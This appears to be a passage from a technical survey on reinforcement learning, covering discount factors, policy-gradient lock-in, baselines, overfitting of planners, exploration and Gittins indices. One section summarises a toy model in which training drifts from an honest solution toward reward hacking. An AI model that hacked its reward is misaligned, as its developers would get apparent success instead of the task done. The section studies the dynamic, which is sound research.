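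The value of going on depends on what the agent does next. Until the agent has learned the right choices further along, it will probably settle for half or less if it goes on, so stopping looks better and going on steadily loses probability. Once the agent has learned the right choice two links ahead, the gamble becomes better than stopping and replaces it as the favored choice, but going on still loses probability. Going on starts to gain only after the agent's choice in the next state has improved too, and by then its probability is tiny.

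Li and colleagues showed how small the probability of going on becomes. Suppose the state two links ahead took t updates to learn. Ignoring constants, the preferences for going on and for stopping later have by then each fallen to about −½ log t. The three preferences always add up to zero, so the preference for the gamble is about log t. The odds of going on against the gamble are therefore about t^(−1/2) divided by t, or t^(−3/2). An action's preference grows at a rate proportional to its probability, so recovery takes about t^(3/2) updates, the inverse of the probability of going on.

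Each pair of links therefore raises the waiting time to the power 1.5. If the states at the end took 1,000 updates and all constants were 1, the waits further back would be about 32,000, 5.6 million, 13 billion and 1.5 × 10^15 updates. Because the number of links can grow in proportion to the effective horizon, the waiting time can grow double exponentially with the horizon.

Li and colleagues designed this worst case carefully. The theorem requires γ above 0.96 and a number of states that grows at least as the sixth power of the effective horizon, which is 10^12 times an unspecified constant at γ = 0.99. Many of these states are copies of the two easy choices at the end of the chain, included so that each copy gets few visits and the first wait is already long. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary tasks behave this way, but it does show that spreading out the starting states isn't enough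 in general, even though it helped the agent escape the bad policy in the two-state world.

#### Regularization and other update rules

One remedy is to keep every action from becoming too rare. Agarwal and colleagues added a penalty, called a log barrier, that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. With a suitable weight on this penalty and spread-out starting states, softmax learning needs only polynomially many updates, though the bound again includes a sixth power of 1/(1−γ). The more common entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, is weaker because it is bounded, and neither group of researchers could prove a polynomial rate for it.

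The natural policy gradient removes the cause more directly. It rescales the gradient to cancel the effects of state visits and the action's probability, so each preference changes in proportion to the advantage alone, however rare the action is. With exact gradients, this method gets within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates, whatever the number of states. At γ = 0.99, where returns can be as high as 100, it gets within 1 of the best return in at most 20,000 updates.

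Another way to avoid getting stuck is to learn later decisions first. *Structure Matters* (2024) describes a method that extends its planning horizon one step at a time and trains each new decision with the later ones already fixed. On the example of Li and colleagues, the number of updates it needs grows at most polynomially in 1/(1−γ), because no state's best action loses probability while later decisions are still being learned.

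TRPO and PPO, two widely used policy-gradient algorithms, are modeled on the natural gradient, and Li and colleagues suggest that its speed helps explain their success. But that speed depends on exact gradients. When the learner has to estimate gradients from samples, the same rescaling that makes the natural gradient fast can cause the learner to get stuck in a bad policy.

### Lock-in without a horizon

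A bandit is a problem with one state, where the agent picks an action, receives a reward and starts again. No action has later consequences, so there is no discount factor to set.

Suppose the agent has picked the same action every time so far, and let q_t be the probability that it tries something else at step t. The probability that it never does is the infinite product

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)…

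As long as each q_t is at most 1/2, −ln(1 − q_t) lies between q_t and 1.4q_t. If S is the sum of all the q_t, the product of all the (1 − q_t) therefore lies between e^(−1.4S) and e^(−S). So the agent has a positive chance of never trying anything else if and only if S is finite.

Let q_t be the probability that the agent tries something other than its current choice at step t. The dividing line for lock-in is a q_t that falls like 1/t. If q_t = 1/(t+1), the chance that the agent has tried nothing else after n steps is 1/(n+1), which goes to zero, so it is certain to try something else eventually. If q_t = 1/(t+1)², the chance that it never tries anything else is exactly 1/2. A learner risks lock-in if its own updates shrink q_t fast enough to make the sum of q_t over all steps finite.

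#### Baselines

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that whether a policy-gradient learner gets stuck can depend on its baseline, a number that such learners usually subtract from each reward before they update. The baseline doesn't change the average update. It is usually used to reduce the variance of the updates, and was supposed to affect only that.

Their simplest bandit has one action that pays 1 and another that pays 0. Subtracting a baseline of −1 turns these rewards into 2 and 1. Both are positive, so whichever action the learner picks becomes more likely. With natural gradients, each pick of the worse action lowers the log-odds of the better one by at least the step size α. After n such picks in a row, the odds of the better action have shrunk by a factor of at least e^(αn). Its probabilities over an endless run of such picks therefore have a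 finite sum, so the learner may never pick it again. In batches of 100 runs at three step sizes, from smallest to largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the worse action.

Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior, because the agent commits to whatever it happened to do first. A high baseline has the opposite effect, because most rewards fall below it and the agent becomes less likely to repeat what it has just tried. This slows convergence but makes the agent less likely to get stuck.

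Variance can't explain why some baselines trap the agent and others don't. Two baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance baseline have the same variance, but only the lower one can trap the agent. In a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, an agent using the minimum-variance baseline sometimes settles on the action worth 0.7, because the baseline can be below 0.7, and then each time the agent takes that action, it becomes more likely to take it again. With a baseline between 0.7 and 1, the agent always learns to take the best action, even though the variance is higher.

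#### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this into a measurable property of an algorithm, the committal rate. If the learner draws the same action forever and the total probability of all other actions falls like 1/t^κ, the committal rate for that action is κ. An algorithm can be certain to reach the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior action.

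An ordinary softmax learner has a rate of exactly 1. Each time it draws an action with a positive reward, it raises that action's preference in proportion to the probability of choosing any other action. The steps shrink along with that probability, which eventually falls like 1/t. Natural gradients without a baseline have an infinite rate because each draw raises the preference by at least a fixed amount. Normalized gradients, which rescale every update to the same length, also have an infinite rate.

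| Method | Exact gradients | Sampled actions | Committal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax gradient | Error falls like 1/t | Reaches the best policy | 1 |
| Natural gradient, no baseline | Error falls exponentially | May lock in | Infinite |
| Normalized gradient | Error falls exponentially | May lock in | Infinite |
| Natural gradient, value baseline | Error falls exponentially | Reaches the best policy | 1 |

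The last row comes from *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023). A value baseline is the average reward of the current policy. When the agent almost always picks one action, this average is almost equal to that action's reward, so drawing the action again barely changes the policy. The variance of the updates is still unbounded, but the agent keeps exploring enough to find the best action with probability 1. The proof assumes the learner knows the true average, which a real learner has to estimate.

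A low committal rate isn't sufficient by itself, since an algorithm that never updates has a rate of 0 and learns nothing. Mei and colleagues also proved a trade-off for algorithms that respond in the same way to good and bad actions. Such an algorithm can be certain to find the best policy only if its error falls no faster than 1/t. They suggest that this trade-off is why fast methods such as PPO often need several random seeds. Running several copies and keeping the best is a reasonable response, because if each copy fails 20% of the time, five independent copies all fail only about 0.03% of the time.

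Mei and colleagues assumed rewards without noise, but later work dropped this assumption for ordinary softmax learning on bandits. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that the learner converges to the best action with noisy rewards if the constant step size is small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this result to any constant step size, and *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extended it to policies that share parameters between actions, under certain conditions.

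These guarantees hold in the limit, which can take a very long time to reach. Suppose an agent that has picked the same action t times in a row tries another with probability 1/(t+1). After a million picks, it has an even chance of picking that action for the next million steps too. In a simulation in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, an agent with a value baseline started with an 88% probability on an action worth 0.95, while the best of its 20 actions was worth 0.97. With very noisy rewards, it stayed near 0.95 for about 8 million updates before it escaped.

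A more direct safeguard is to draw actions from a policy other than the one being learned, give every action enough probability, and correct the updates for the difference between the two policies. Chung and colleagues proved that natural gradients then reach the best action with any bounded baseline. The minimum probability may shrink over time, but only more slowly than 1/√t, so a constant rate of random actions is enough.

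### An honest solution and a hack

The same dynamics can determine which of two successful strategies an agent learns. Geodesic Research, a group that studies how to prepare language models for reinforcement learning, published a toy model of this in 2026. The agent again makes a single choice, now between three actions. It can fail, which earns 0; try to solve the task honestly, which works 80% of the time and so earns 0.8 on average; or hack the reward, which always earns 1.

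The agent's preference for each action changes by the action's probability times its advantage. Suppose the agent starts out failing 88% of the time, solving honestly 10% and hacking 2%. Its average reward is 0.1, so the advantages are 0.7 for the honest solution and 0.9 for the hack. Multiplying by the probabilities gives updates of 0.07 and 0.018. The preference for the honest solution grows almost four times as fast, even though that solution earns less, because the agent tries it five times as often. Geodesic describes this as a rich-get-richer effect.

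The honest solution's lead doesn't last. Once failures have become rare, the average reward is close to 0.8, so the honest solution has almost no advantage, while the hack still has one of about 0.2. If the hack then has probability k, the preference for it rises by 0.2k(1−k) per unit of step size, and the preference for the honest solution falls by the same amount. The hack therefore gains at every update, but slowly while k is small. With a step size of 0.1, it takes about 1,400 updates to grow from 2% to half of all attempts, and about 12,800 if it starts from 0.2%. With exact gradients, the policy in this model always reaches the highest reward eventually, so the honest phase is a case of slow correction.

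Here the honest solution is the persistent policy that counts as bad under the reward. More training corrects this by replacing it with the hack, which is an unwelcome outcome.

Sampling makes the outcome of a fixed-length run uncertain. Geodesic simulated a learner that draws a group of attempts and compares each with the group's average, much as GRPO does. In a group of eight, a hack with a probability of 2% is absent 85% of the time, and the learner then gets no direct evidence about it. If the hack happens to appear early, it becomes more probable, and later updates reinforce the increase. With small groups and large steps, runs from the same starting point ended up with very different mixtures of honest solutions and hacks. Some learners began to hack from starting points where a learner with exact gradients would have stayed honest for the whole run.

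However, the hack keeps its probability when no attempt in a group uses it. If every attempt is honest, the successes and failures all belong to the same action, so their deviations from the average cancel out and the policy doesn't change. In this model, sampling mostly affects when the agent discovers the hack. That can decide the result of a real run, which ends after a limited number of updates.

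If two strategies earn the same reward, nothing corrects an early lead by one of them. Geodesic proved that, with exact gradients and very small steps, the ratio of the probabilities of two equally good actions keeps growing in favor of the one that starts out more likely. In another version of the model, the competing options are motives that produce the same behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere. The motive that is initially more likely comes to dominate, and the training rewards are the same whichever motive that is.

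Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition, not as evidence about language models. In language models, the starting probabilities alone don't determine how training goes. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a model that hacks more often before training can take longer to become a habitual hacker.

### What a different discount factor would change

Neither the bandits nor the toy model has a discount factor, so their failures come entirely from how the learner samples and updates. These failures also occur in tasks with many steps. Chung and colleagues trained agents with natural gradients in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the two adjacent rooms and 1 in the furthest. All agents had γ = 0.99 and used exact action values. In averages over 50 runs, agents with low baselines became nearly deterministic early and often settled on poor policies. With the lowest baseline,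 they never learned to reach any goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines got better returns with the same horizon.

In the long chain of Agarwal and colleagues, the obstacle is the distance to the reward, which is set by the task. Lowering γ doesn't shorten that distance, and it makes the signal even fainter. At γ = 0.9, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth about 10^−46 of its undiscounted value, so γ must be high for the reward to be worth pursuing.

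The discount factor affects the cascade more directly, because it limits how long a chain is worth following. When the choice is between 0.5 now and 1 later, waiting is better for up to 6 steps at γ = 0.9 and up to 68 steps at γ = 0.99. A lower γ therefore shortens the cascade, but only by making it optimal to stop early. The agent would learn its optimal policy sooner but collect a reward of 0.5 instead of 1.

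A longer task also gives the agent more chances to commit too early. Suppose it has to make 20 separate choices, each with an independent 5% risk of permanently settling on the wrong action. It has a 64% chance of getting at least one permanently wrong, even though the risk at each choice does not depend on the horizon.

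## When does planning less far ahead give a better policy?

Planning far ahead can hurt an agent that has a poor model of its environment. Suppose an agent estimates a model from limited observations, computes the best policy for that model, and follows that policy in the real environment. Its designer judges the result at one discount factor, the evaluation γ, but the agent can plan less far ahead by using a lower one. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that planning with the lower γ can produce a better policy, even when judged at the evaluation γ.

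We can see why by making the rewards in the two-state world uncertain. Staying home still gives 1 per step, but staying away now gives 2 with some fixed probability and otherwise nothing. The agent knows everything except this probability. It has seen five rewards from staying away and treats their average as the true expected reward. We evaluate its policy with γ = 0.99.

Leaving looks worthwhile when γ times the estimated average is above 1. An agent planning with γ = 0.99 therefore leaves if at least three of the five rewards were 2, while one planning with γ = 0.8 leaves only if at least four were.

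| True average reward away | Right choice | Planning γ | Chance of error after 5 observations | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stay home | 0.8 | 2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Stay home | 0.99 | 10% | 0% |
| 1.2 | Leave | 0.8 | 66% | 100% |
| 1.2 | Leave | 0.99 | 32% | 0% |

The lower γ prevents most of the errors if staying away is really worse, and each of those errors would cut the return from 100 to 49.5. If staying away is really better, the lower γ makes errors more likely, and more data makes them certain. Planning less far ahead therefore helps only when it prevents more damage from bad estimates than it causes by optimizing the wrong objective.

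### The two-part bound

Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on the planning loss, which is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one, in the state where the shortfall is largest. Write H for the effective horizon the agent plans with and Hₑ for the one its designer uses. If the agent knows the rewards, none of them is negative, and it has n observations of every action in every state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

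R(Hₑ − H) + 2RH² √(ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n)

Here R is the largest reward, S the number of states, A the number of actions and N the number of candidate policies. The first term is the loss from optimizing the wrong objective, and it is zero when H equals Hₑ. The second is the loss from estimation error. It shrinks with more data but grows with the square of the planning horizon, because errors in the transition probabilities affect values that can be as large as RH, and they recur at every step the agent plans for. A second version of the bound also covers rewards estimated from data.

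A candidate policy is one that would be best for at least some transition probabilities, given the known rewards. At γ = 0 there is only one candidate, barring ties, because the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward wherever it leads. At a higher γ, the best action also depends on where each action leads, so different transition probabilities can make different policies best.

No candidate drops out as γ rises. For example, if a policy is best in some world at γ = 0.5, it is also best at γ = 0.9 in a slower version of that world, where each action leaves the agent in place with probability 8/9 and otherwise has its original effect. Every policy is worth exactly five times as much in the slower world at γ = 0.9 as in the original at γ = 0.5, so the same policy is still best. As γ approaches 1, the number of candidates reaches at least A^(S−2) for S states and A actions,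 provided the highest reward isn't available in every state. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies are candidates.

An agent with a longer horizon chooses from a larger set of policies using the same noisy data, so it is more likely to overfit, which means picking a policy that only looks good because of the noise.

In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) estimated how fast the set grows. They drew random transition probabilities for problems with ten states and two actions until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new best policy. The number of distinct best policies rose roughly as 11e^γ − 10, from 1 at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99. This is far below 256, presumably because random draws rarely produce the special transitions that the proof relies on.

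The growth in the number of candidates, N, affects the bound much less than the horizon does. N appears inside a logarithm, so with δ = 0.01, going from 1 to 20 candidates raises the estimation error by less than a fifth. Over the same range of γ, H² grows 10,000-fold.

The bound is also too loose to use for choosing γ. In these ten-state problems, with rewards of at most 1 and an evaluation γ of 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100. Even with 100,000 observations of every action in every state, the bound is about 92 for an effective horizon of 10, 83 for a horizon of 33 and 150 for a horizon of 100. With 20 observations, the bound is lowest at γ = 0, where it is almost 100. Arumugam and colleagues calculated that a γ of 0.99 gives the lowest bound only above about 900,000 observations.

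### Experiments on random problems

In experiments, an intermediate γ is best over a much wider range of data sizes. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, in which each action could lead to five randomly chosen states. For each problem, they created 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 runs of ten random steps). The agent estimated both rewards and transitions, planned with one of eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and was scored using a discount factor of 0.99.

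The best planning γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data, including within almost every problem. In a typical problem, the average loss stayed below 5 and policies were worth roughly 70 to 80, so even a badly chosen γ lowered a policy's value by only a few percent. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment without noise in the rewards and found the same pattern.

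Planning depth has a similar effect. On a task too large to solve exactly, Jiang and colleagues tested a search algorithm that looks ahead by simulating possible futures from the current state. An intermediate depth earned the most reward at each of 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulations per decision, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

A designer who doesn't know the true environment can't calculate the best γ, but can estimate it by cross-validation, planning on part of the data and scoring the policy on the rest. In the random problems, cross-validation came close to the best fixed γ at every data size. But it can be biased, because a small held-out sample contains less randomness than the real environment and may make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

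These random problems probably favor short planning. Each action can lead to any of half the states, so the effects of a choice fade within a few steps and planning with a low γ misses little. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, studied what limits the loss from planning with a low γ when the model is accurate. Two relevant properties are how much values differ between states and how strongly actions affect the next state. If actions have no effect on the next state, planning with γ = 0 loses nothing.

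### Discounting as regularization

Shortening the horizon is only one way to stop an agent from fitting noise. Arumugam and colleagues kept the full γ but had the agent plan as if it would sometimes act at random, which makes it harder to tailor a policy to errors in the model. As with γ, an intermediate amount of randomness was best, but the best amount fell as data accumulated, whereas the best γ rose.

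Such restraints are called regularization. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for several bootstrapping methods a lower γ is exactly equivalent to a familiar kind. These methods move the estimate V for a state in proportion to r + γV′ − V, where r is the reward and V′ the estimate for the next state. For a higher evaluation discount factor γₑ, this equals

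(γ/γₑ) × [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV′ − V − ((γₑ−γ)/γ)V]

The bracket contains an ordinary update at γₑ with slightly larger rewards, plus a final term that pulls the estimate towards zero. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the size of this term is 10% of V. It applies only when a state appears in the data, so it has little effect on rarely visited states, where estimates are least reliable.

Amit and colleagues tested this on 4×4 grids with a randomly placed goal, averaging over 1,000 random problems with an evaluation γ of 0.99. With little data, lowering γ made the value estimates considerably more accurate, and so did keeping γ at 0.99 and adding a standard penalty on large estimates. Both methods worked better when the data covered the states evenly, and they helped more when the agent drifted slowly through the grid, since a short run then covers only a small part of it.

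They also tested the effect on policies. In each of five rounds, an agent collected ten-step runs, estimated action values, and switched to the actions with the highest estimates. The best γ was lower when the agent collected less data per round, and combining a lower γ with the standard penalty could do considerably better than using either alone.

### Learning from a fixed data set

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from previously collected data. In *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied random problems on a 30×30 grid with ten actions per state and an evaluation γ of 0.95. They hid half of the state-action pairs from the agent. The agent was supposed to consider only actions that appeared in the data, but it wrongly treated some hidden pairs as available, equal to 4% to 12% of the number of visible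 pairs.

Averaged over 100 problems, a lower γ substantially reduced the largest error in the value estimates, and the best γ fell as the number of wrongly included pairs rose. However, this experiment measured only the accuracy of the estimates, and more accurate estimates don't always give a better policy.

Hu and colleagues measured policies on simulated robots, using training data that mixed 50 runs of moderate quality with a varying number of nearly random ones. On a hopping task without the random runs, an offline method called BCQ scored 52.8 at γ = 0.99 and 40.3 at γ = 0.9. With 100 random runs added, it scored 1.0 at γ = 0.99 and 41.6 at γ = 0.9. The lower γ lowered the score on clean data but prevented a near-total failure on noisy data. On a running task, the lower γ changed BCQ's scores by less than 2 points at every noise level.

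Hu and colleagues also interpret a low γ as pessimism. They consider a version of the environment that has a small chance ε, at every step, of moving the agent to the worst possible state. The best policy for this version at discount factor γ is the same as the best policy for the original environment at (1−ε)γ. An agent with a lower γ therefore plans as if its model could fail at any step, which is sensible when the data is poor.

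#### Hidden information and unpredictable surroundings

An agent may also lack information about its current state. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) merged the states of 10,000 random ten-state problems into fewer and fewer observations. The critical discount factor, above which the best policy no longer changes, tended to fall as more states looked alike to the agent. When all ten states shared a single observation, γ = 0 gave the same best policy as higher values.

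Part of this result comes from how the states were merged. In the merged problem, all hidden states behind an observation are equally likely, whatever the agent did before. In reality, even a blind agent can improve its position by repeatedly choosing the right action, and it may need a high γ to see the benefit.

They also trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, using the policy-gradient method PPO. With exact sensors, the highest γ tested, 0.98, earned the most reward. With moderately noisy sensors, some lower values earned more. When the sensors were very noisy, none of the tested values worked.

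The best γ can even differ between situations within one task. In *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025), a cart could earn a moderate reward in a central zone or a higher one in a zone to its left or right. In some episodes the high-reward zone stayed where it was, and in others it usually switched sides at every step. The agents learned offline with a model in which the zone never moved. A longer horizon helped them reach the zone in episodes where it stayed still, but long-term planning could be catastrophic in episodes where it moved. For such cases, *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that learns how much model error accumulates around each state and shortens the planning horizon accordingly.

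### Raising the discount factor during training

If the best γ rises with the amount of data, an agent that keeps learning could start with a low γ and raise it. Amit and colleagues trace such schedules to Prokhorov and Wunsch (1997). Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, extended the idea to a series of related tasks. Their agent reuses what it learned about transitions in earlier tasks, so its model of each new task starts out more accurate and it can plan further ahead.

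In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015) gradually raised γ while training DQN, a form of Q-learning that estimates values with a neural network. They reduced 1−γ by 2% every 250,000 steps, which lengthened the effective horizon by about 2% each time. Over 20 million steps, γ rose from about 0.95 to 0.99.

At that point, agents with the rising γ had higher average scores than agents with a constant γ of 0.99 in four of five Atari games. In Q*bert, they averaged 13,031 points, while the constant-γ agents averaged 7,960. Much of this advantage came from learning faster, since the gap had narrowed to 13,997 against 12,958 after 50 million steps. Combining the rising γ with a shrinking learning rate gave better final scores in all six games tested. When γ kept rising beyond 0.99, scores fell sharply and the network greatly overestimated values.

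### When a low discount factor is the cause

A low γ can also produce a bad policy without any estimation error, if it is below the critical discount factor. A policy that remains best from that value up to γ = 1 is called Blackwell optimal. The name comes from Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite problem has such a policy. When staying away gives an average reward of 1.2, the critical value is 1/1.2, or about 0.83, so the agent with γ = 0.8 never leaves home, however much data it has. Raising γ further above the critical value brings no benefit and makes the agent more sensitive to errors in its model.

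The highest γ isn't always best for the designer's real goal. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) scored agents on the total reward they collected in 12 steps. In one task, the agent had to accept a small penalty to reach a large reward, and a high γ was best. In another, an agent with a high γ took a long route to a large reward first and had no time left for a smaller one, while an agent with a low γ collected both. In a third task, where wind could push the agent into a penalty, an intermediate γ was best.

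Van Seijen and colleagues then tested whether a low γ also makes the right policy harder to learn. They used a chain of 50 states in which always going left is best at any γ. To rule out exploration problems, they updated every state and action in turn, more than 100,000 times. A tabular learner found the right policy at every γ. Learners that shared parameters between neighboring states could also represent the correct values exactly, but they failed when γ was below some threshold. This threshold was higher when more states shared each parameter.

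Van Seijen and colleagues attribute the failure to how much action gaps vary in size between states. Small gaps alone don't explain it, because making all rewards 100 times larger had no significant effect. At γ = 0.5, a reward 50 steps away is worth about 10^−15 of its full value, so the gaps far from the goal are vastly smaller than those next to it. A table can rank two actions by a tiny difference, but a learner that shares parameters between states tends to reduce the large errors near the goal and lose the tiny differences elsewhere.

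To test this, they had the learner store the logarithm of each value, which makes the gaps more similar in size. The learner then found the right policy on the chain at low discount factors too. On Atari games, DQN with this change did best at γ = 0.96, compared with 0.99 for ordinary DQN, but much lower values such as 0.5 brought no overall improvement.

### Fixed data and fresh data

Further training on a fixed data set can't correct a policy that comes from errors in that data, because it only brings the agent closer to the best policy for its wrong model. The bad policy is as permanent as in lock-in, although here the agent never had a chance to collect more data. A lower γ can give it a better policy from the same data, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

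New data can correct the model if the agent's policy takes it where the model is wrong. Suppose the true average reward for staying away from home is 0.5, but three of the first five rewards were 2, so the agent estimates 1.2 and leaves home. If the next two rewards are 0, which happens 56% of the time, its estimate falls to 0.86 and it goes back.

Planning less far ahead doesn't fix an estimate that is too low, because such an estimate leads to lock-in. Suppose staying away gives an average reward of 1.2, but only two of the five observed rewards were 2. The estimate is then 0.8, and an agent that always follows its plan stays home at any γ.

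A low planning γ can cause the same problem even when the estimate is right. At γ = 0.8, an agent with the correct estimate of 1.2 still stays home and learns nothing more about being away. François-Lavet and colleagues warn that a lower γ reduces exploration this way and can trap an agent in a local optimum. In the Atari game Seaquest, two of their five runs with a rising γ scored above 11,000, but the other three stopped near 2,575, below every run with a constant γ of 0.99. One trapped agent escaped after they increased its rate of random actions.

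## When does patience help a learner escape a bad policy?

So far, agents have mostly explored by chance, through random actions or the randomness of their own policies. An agent can also explore on purpose, by working out what it might learn from an option and how it could use that knowledge. A high discount factor often helps such an agent, because it makes the later benefits of a discovery count for more.

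### What one try is worth

Suppose an agent knows that one option pays s per step, with s between 0 and 1. A second option pays 1 at every step with probability p, and otherwise pays 0 at every step, so a single try settles which it is. If the second option is bad, the agent goes back to the first and has lost s once. If it is good, the agent gains 1−s at every step from then on, which is worth (1−s)/(1−γ). Trying is therefore worthwhile when

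p(1−s)/(1−γ) > (1−p)s

or, rearranged, when

s < p/(1 − γ(1−p))

With p = 0.1, this threshold is 0.18 at γ = 0.5, 0.53 at γ = 0.9 and 0.92 at γ = 0.99. An agent that ignored what it might learn would compare s with the second option's average reward of 0.1, whatever its γ. At s = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, never trying is worth 50 and trying once is worth 54.55. The try gives less reward on average than the known option, so the whole gain comes from what the agent learns. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information.

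The same reasoning applies to the two-state world, where staying home gives a reward of 1 per step. Suppose the agent believes that staying away gives 2 per step with probability p and otherwise nothing. Finding out means giving up more reward here, because an agent that finds nothing goes three steps without reward: one to leave, one to stay away and one to return. Leaving is worthwhile if p is above 25% at γ = 0.9, 3% at γ = 0.99 and 0.3% at γ = 0.999. The greedy value learner couldn't make this calculation, because its table didn't record how uncertain its estimates were.

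The threshold for s is a Gittins index. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe this index as the value of a sure alternative at which an uncertain option is just worth trying. If the options are independent and only the chosen one changes, always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal.

Their introductory example shows why average payoffs are a poor guide. An agent has an open box containing 10 and can open two closed boxes for 1 each. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and both are otherwise empty. The agent can keep only one prize. After the opening fee, the closed boxes are worth 6 and 2.6 on average, but the agent should still open one because the 10 remains available. The first box has an index of 12 and the second has an index of 13, so the agent should start with the second, despite its lower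 average. This earns 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for the opposite order and 10 for stopping at once.

### Optimal agents can still stop learning

When payoffs are random, one try is no longer enough to show which option is better, and an unlucky agent may give up on the better one. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a firm that chooses between two prices without knowing how likely each customer is to buy at either price. Rothschild showed that even a firm whose pricing policy maximizes its expected discounted profit has a positive probability of settling on the worse price forever.

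For example, an agent might choose between a known option that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and an unknown option that gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability at each step. The agent initially considers 80% and 20% equally likely values for this probability. Each success multiplies the odds that it is 80% by four, and each failure divides them by four. The best policy is to keep trying the unknown option until failures outnumber successes by a certain margin, then return permanently to the known option.

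| γ | Margin at which the agent gives up | Chance of giving up on a good option | Average tries before giving up on a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 6.3% | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.6% | 5 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.1% | 8.3 |

As γ rises, the chance of lock-in falls roughly in proportion to 1−γ, but it stays above zero while γ is below 1. This lock-in happens even when the algorithm works correctly. At γ = 0.99, the agent stops trying the option while it still assigns a 1.5% probability to the option being good, because further tries would lose more expected reward than they would gain.

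Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended Rothschild's result to discounted problems with several options and more general rewards. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, stresses that the result depends on discounting and describes a 1981 proof by Frank Kelly for two options that each succeed or fail. Kelly showed that, under a technical condition on the agent's initial beliefs, the Gittins rule simplifies as γ approaches 1 to choosing the option with fewer failures so far and breaking ties in favor of the one with more successes.

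An agent that follows this limiting rule can't stay with one option forever unless that option stops failing, so it eventually identifies the better one. But if the options succeed 80% and 60% of the time, it still chooses the worse one in about a third of all steps, however long it runs. With γ below 1, the optimal agent starts close to this rule, gradually moves away from it, and eventually chooses the same option every time.

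#### Choices that reveal nothing

An agent can also stop learning while it keeps acting on its best current estimate. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example in which a seller knows that the chance of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. Both formulas give 50% at a price of 1, so the seller learns nothing about which is true from whether a customer buys at that price. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of 2/3 and maximizes immediate revenue will charge exactly 1, and its belief will never change. It will earn 0.5 per customer, whereas the best price would earn 0.54 if the first formula is true (at a price of 0.78) or 0.53 if the second is (at 1.33).

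The seller can end up at this belief without starting there. Loertscher and McLennan (2020) explain in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* that learning slows down as the belief gets closer to such a point, because the chosen action reveals less and less. Suppose each observation is equally likely to halve the distance to the point or to increase it by half. One move of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so over time the belief drifts towards the point and gets stuck.

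Loertscher and McLennan proved that these traps can survive when the agent explores optimally and gives the future a small positive weight. When γ is close to 1, however, choosing an almost uninformative action is generally a mistake. Patience can therefore remove this kind of trap, because a seller can test a slightly different price at very little cost. In Rothschild's problem, the agent has only two options and must give up a fixed amount each time it tries the other one, so patience only makes lock-in less likely. A simple rule can also prevent the trap without far-sighted planning. Harrison and colleagues proved that a seller who keeps the price a fixed distance away from the uninformative one learns the true formula exponentially fast.

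### Agents that expect disaster

An agent may also expect any change to end in disaster. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent too demanding for any computer to run. AIXI starts with a prior that gives some probability to every environment a program could describe. It updates these probabilities as it observes the world and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. It therefore takes full account of the value of information, but it calculates that value using its prior.

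Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy a computer could follow, there is a prior, which they call a dogmatic prior, that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as it expects enough reward from doing so. Most of the prior's weight goes to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. About ε of the weight goes to the ordinary range of environments. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and values are rescaled to the same range, AIXI expects deviating to be worth less than ε, so it follows the policy whenever it expects the policy to be worth more than ε.

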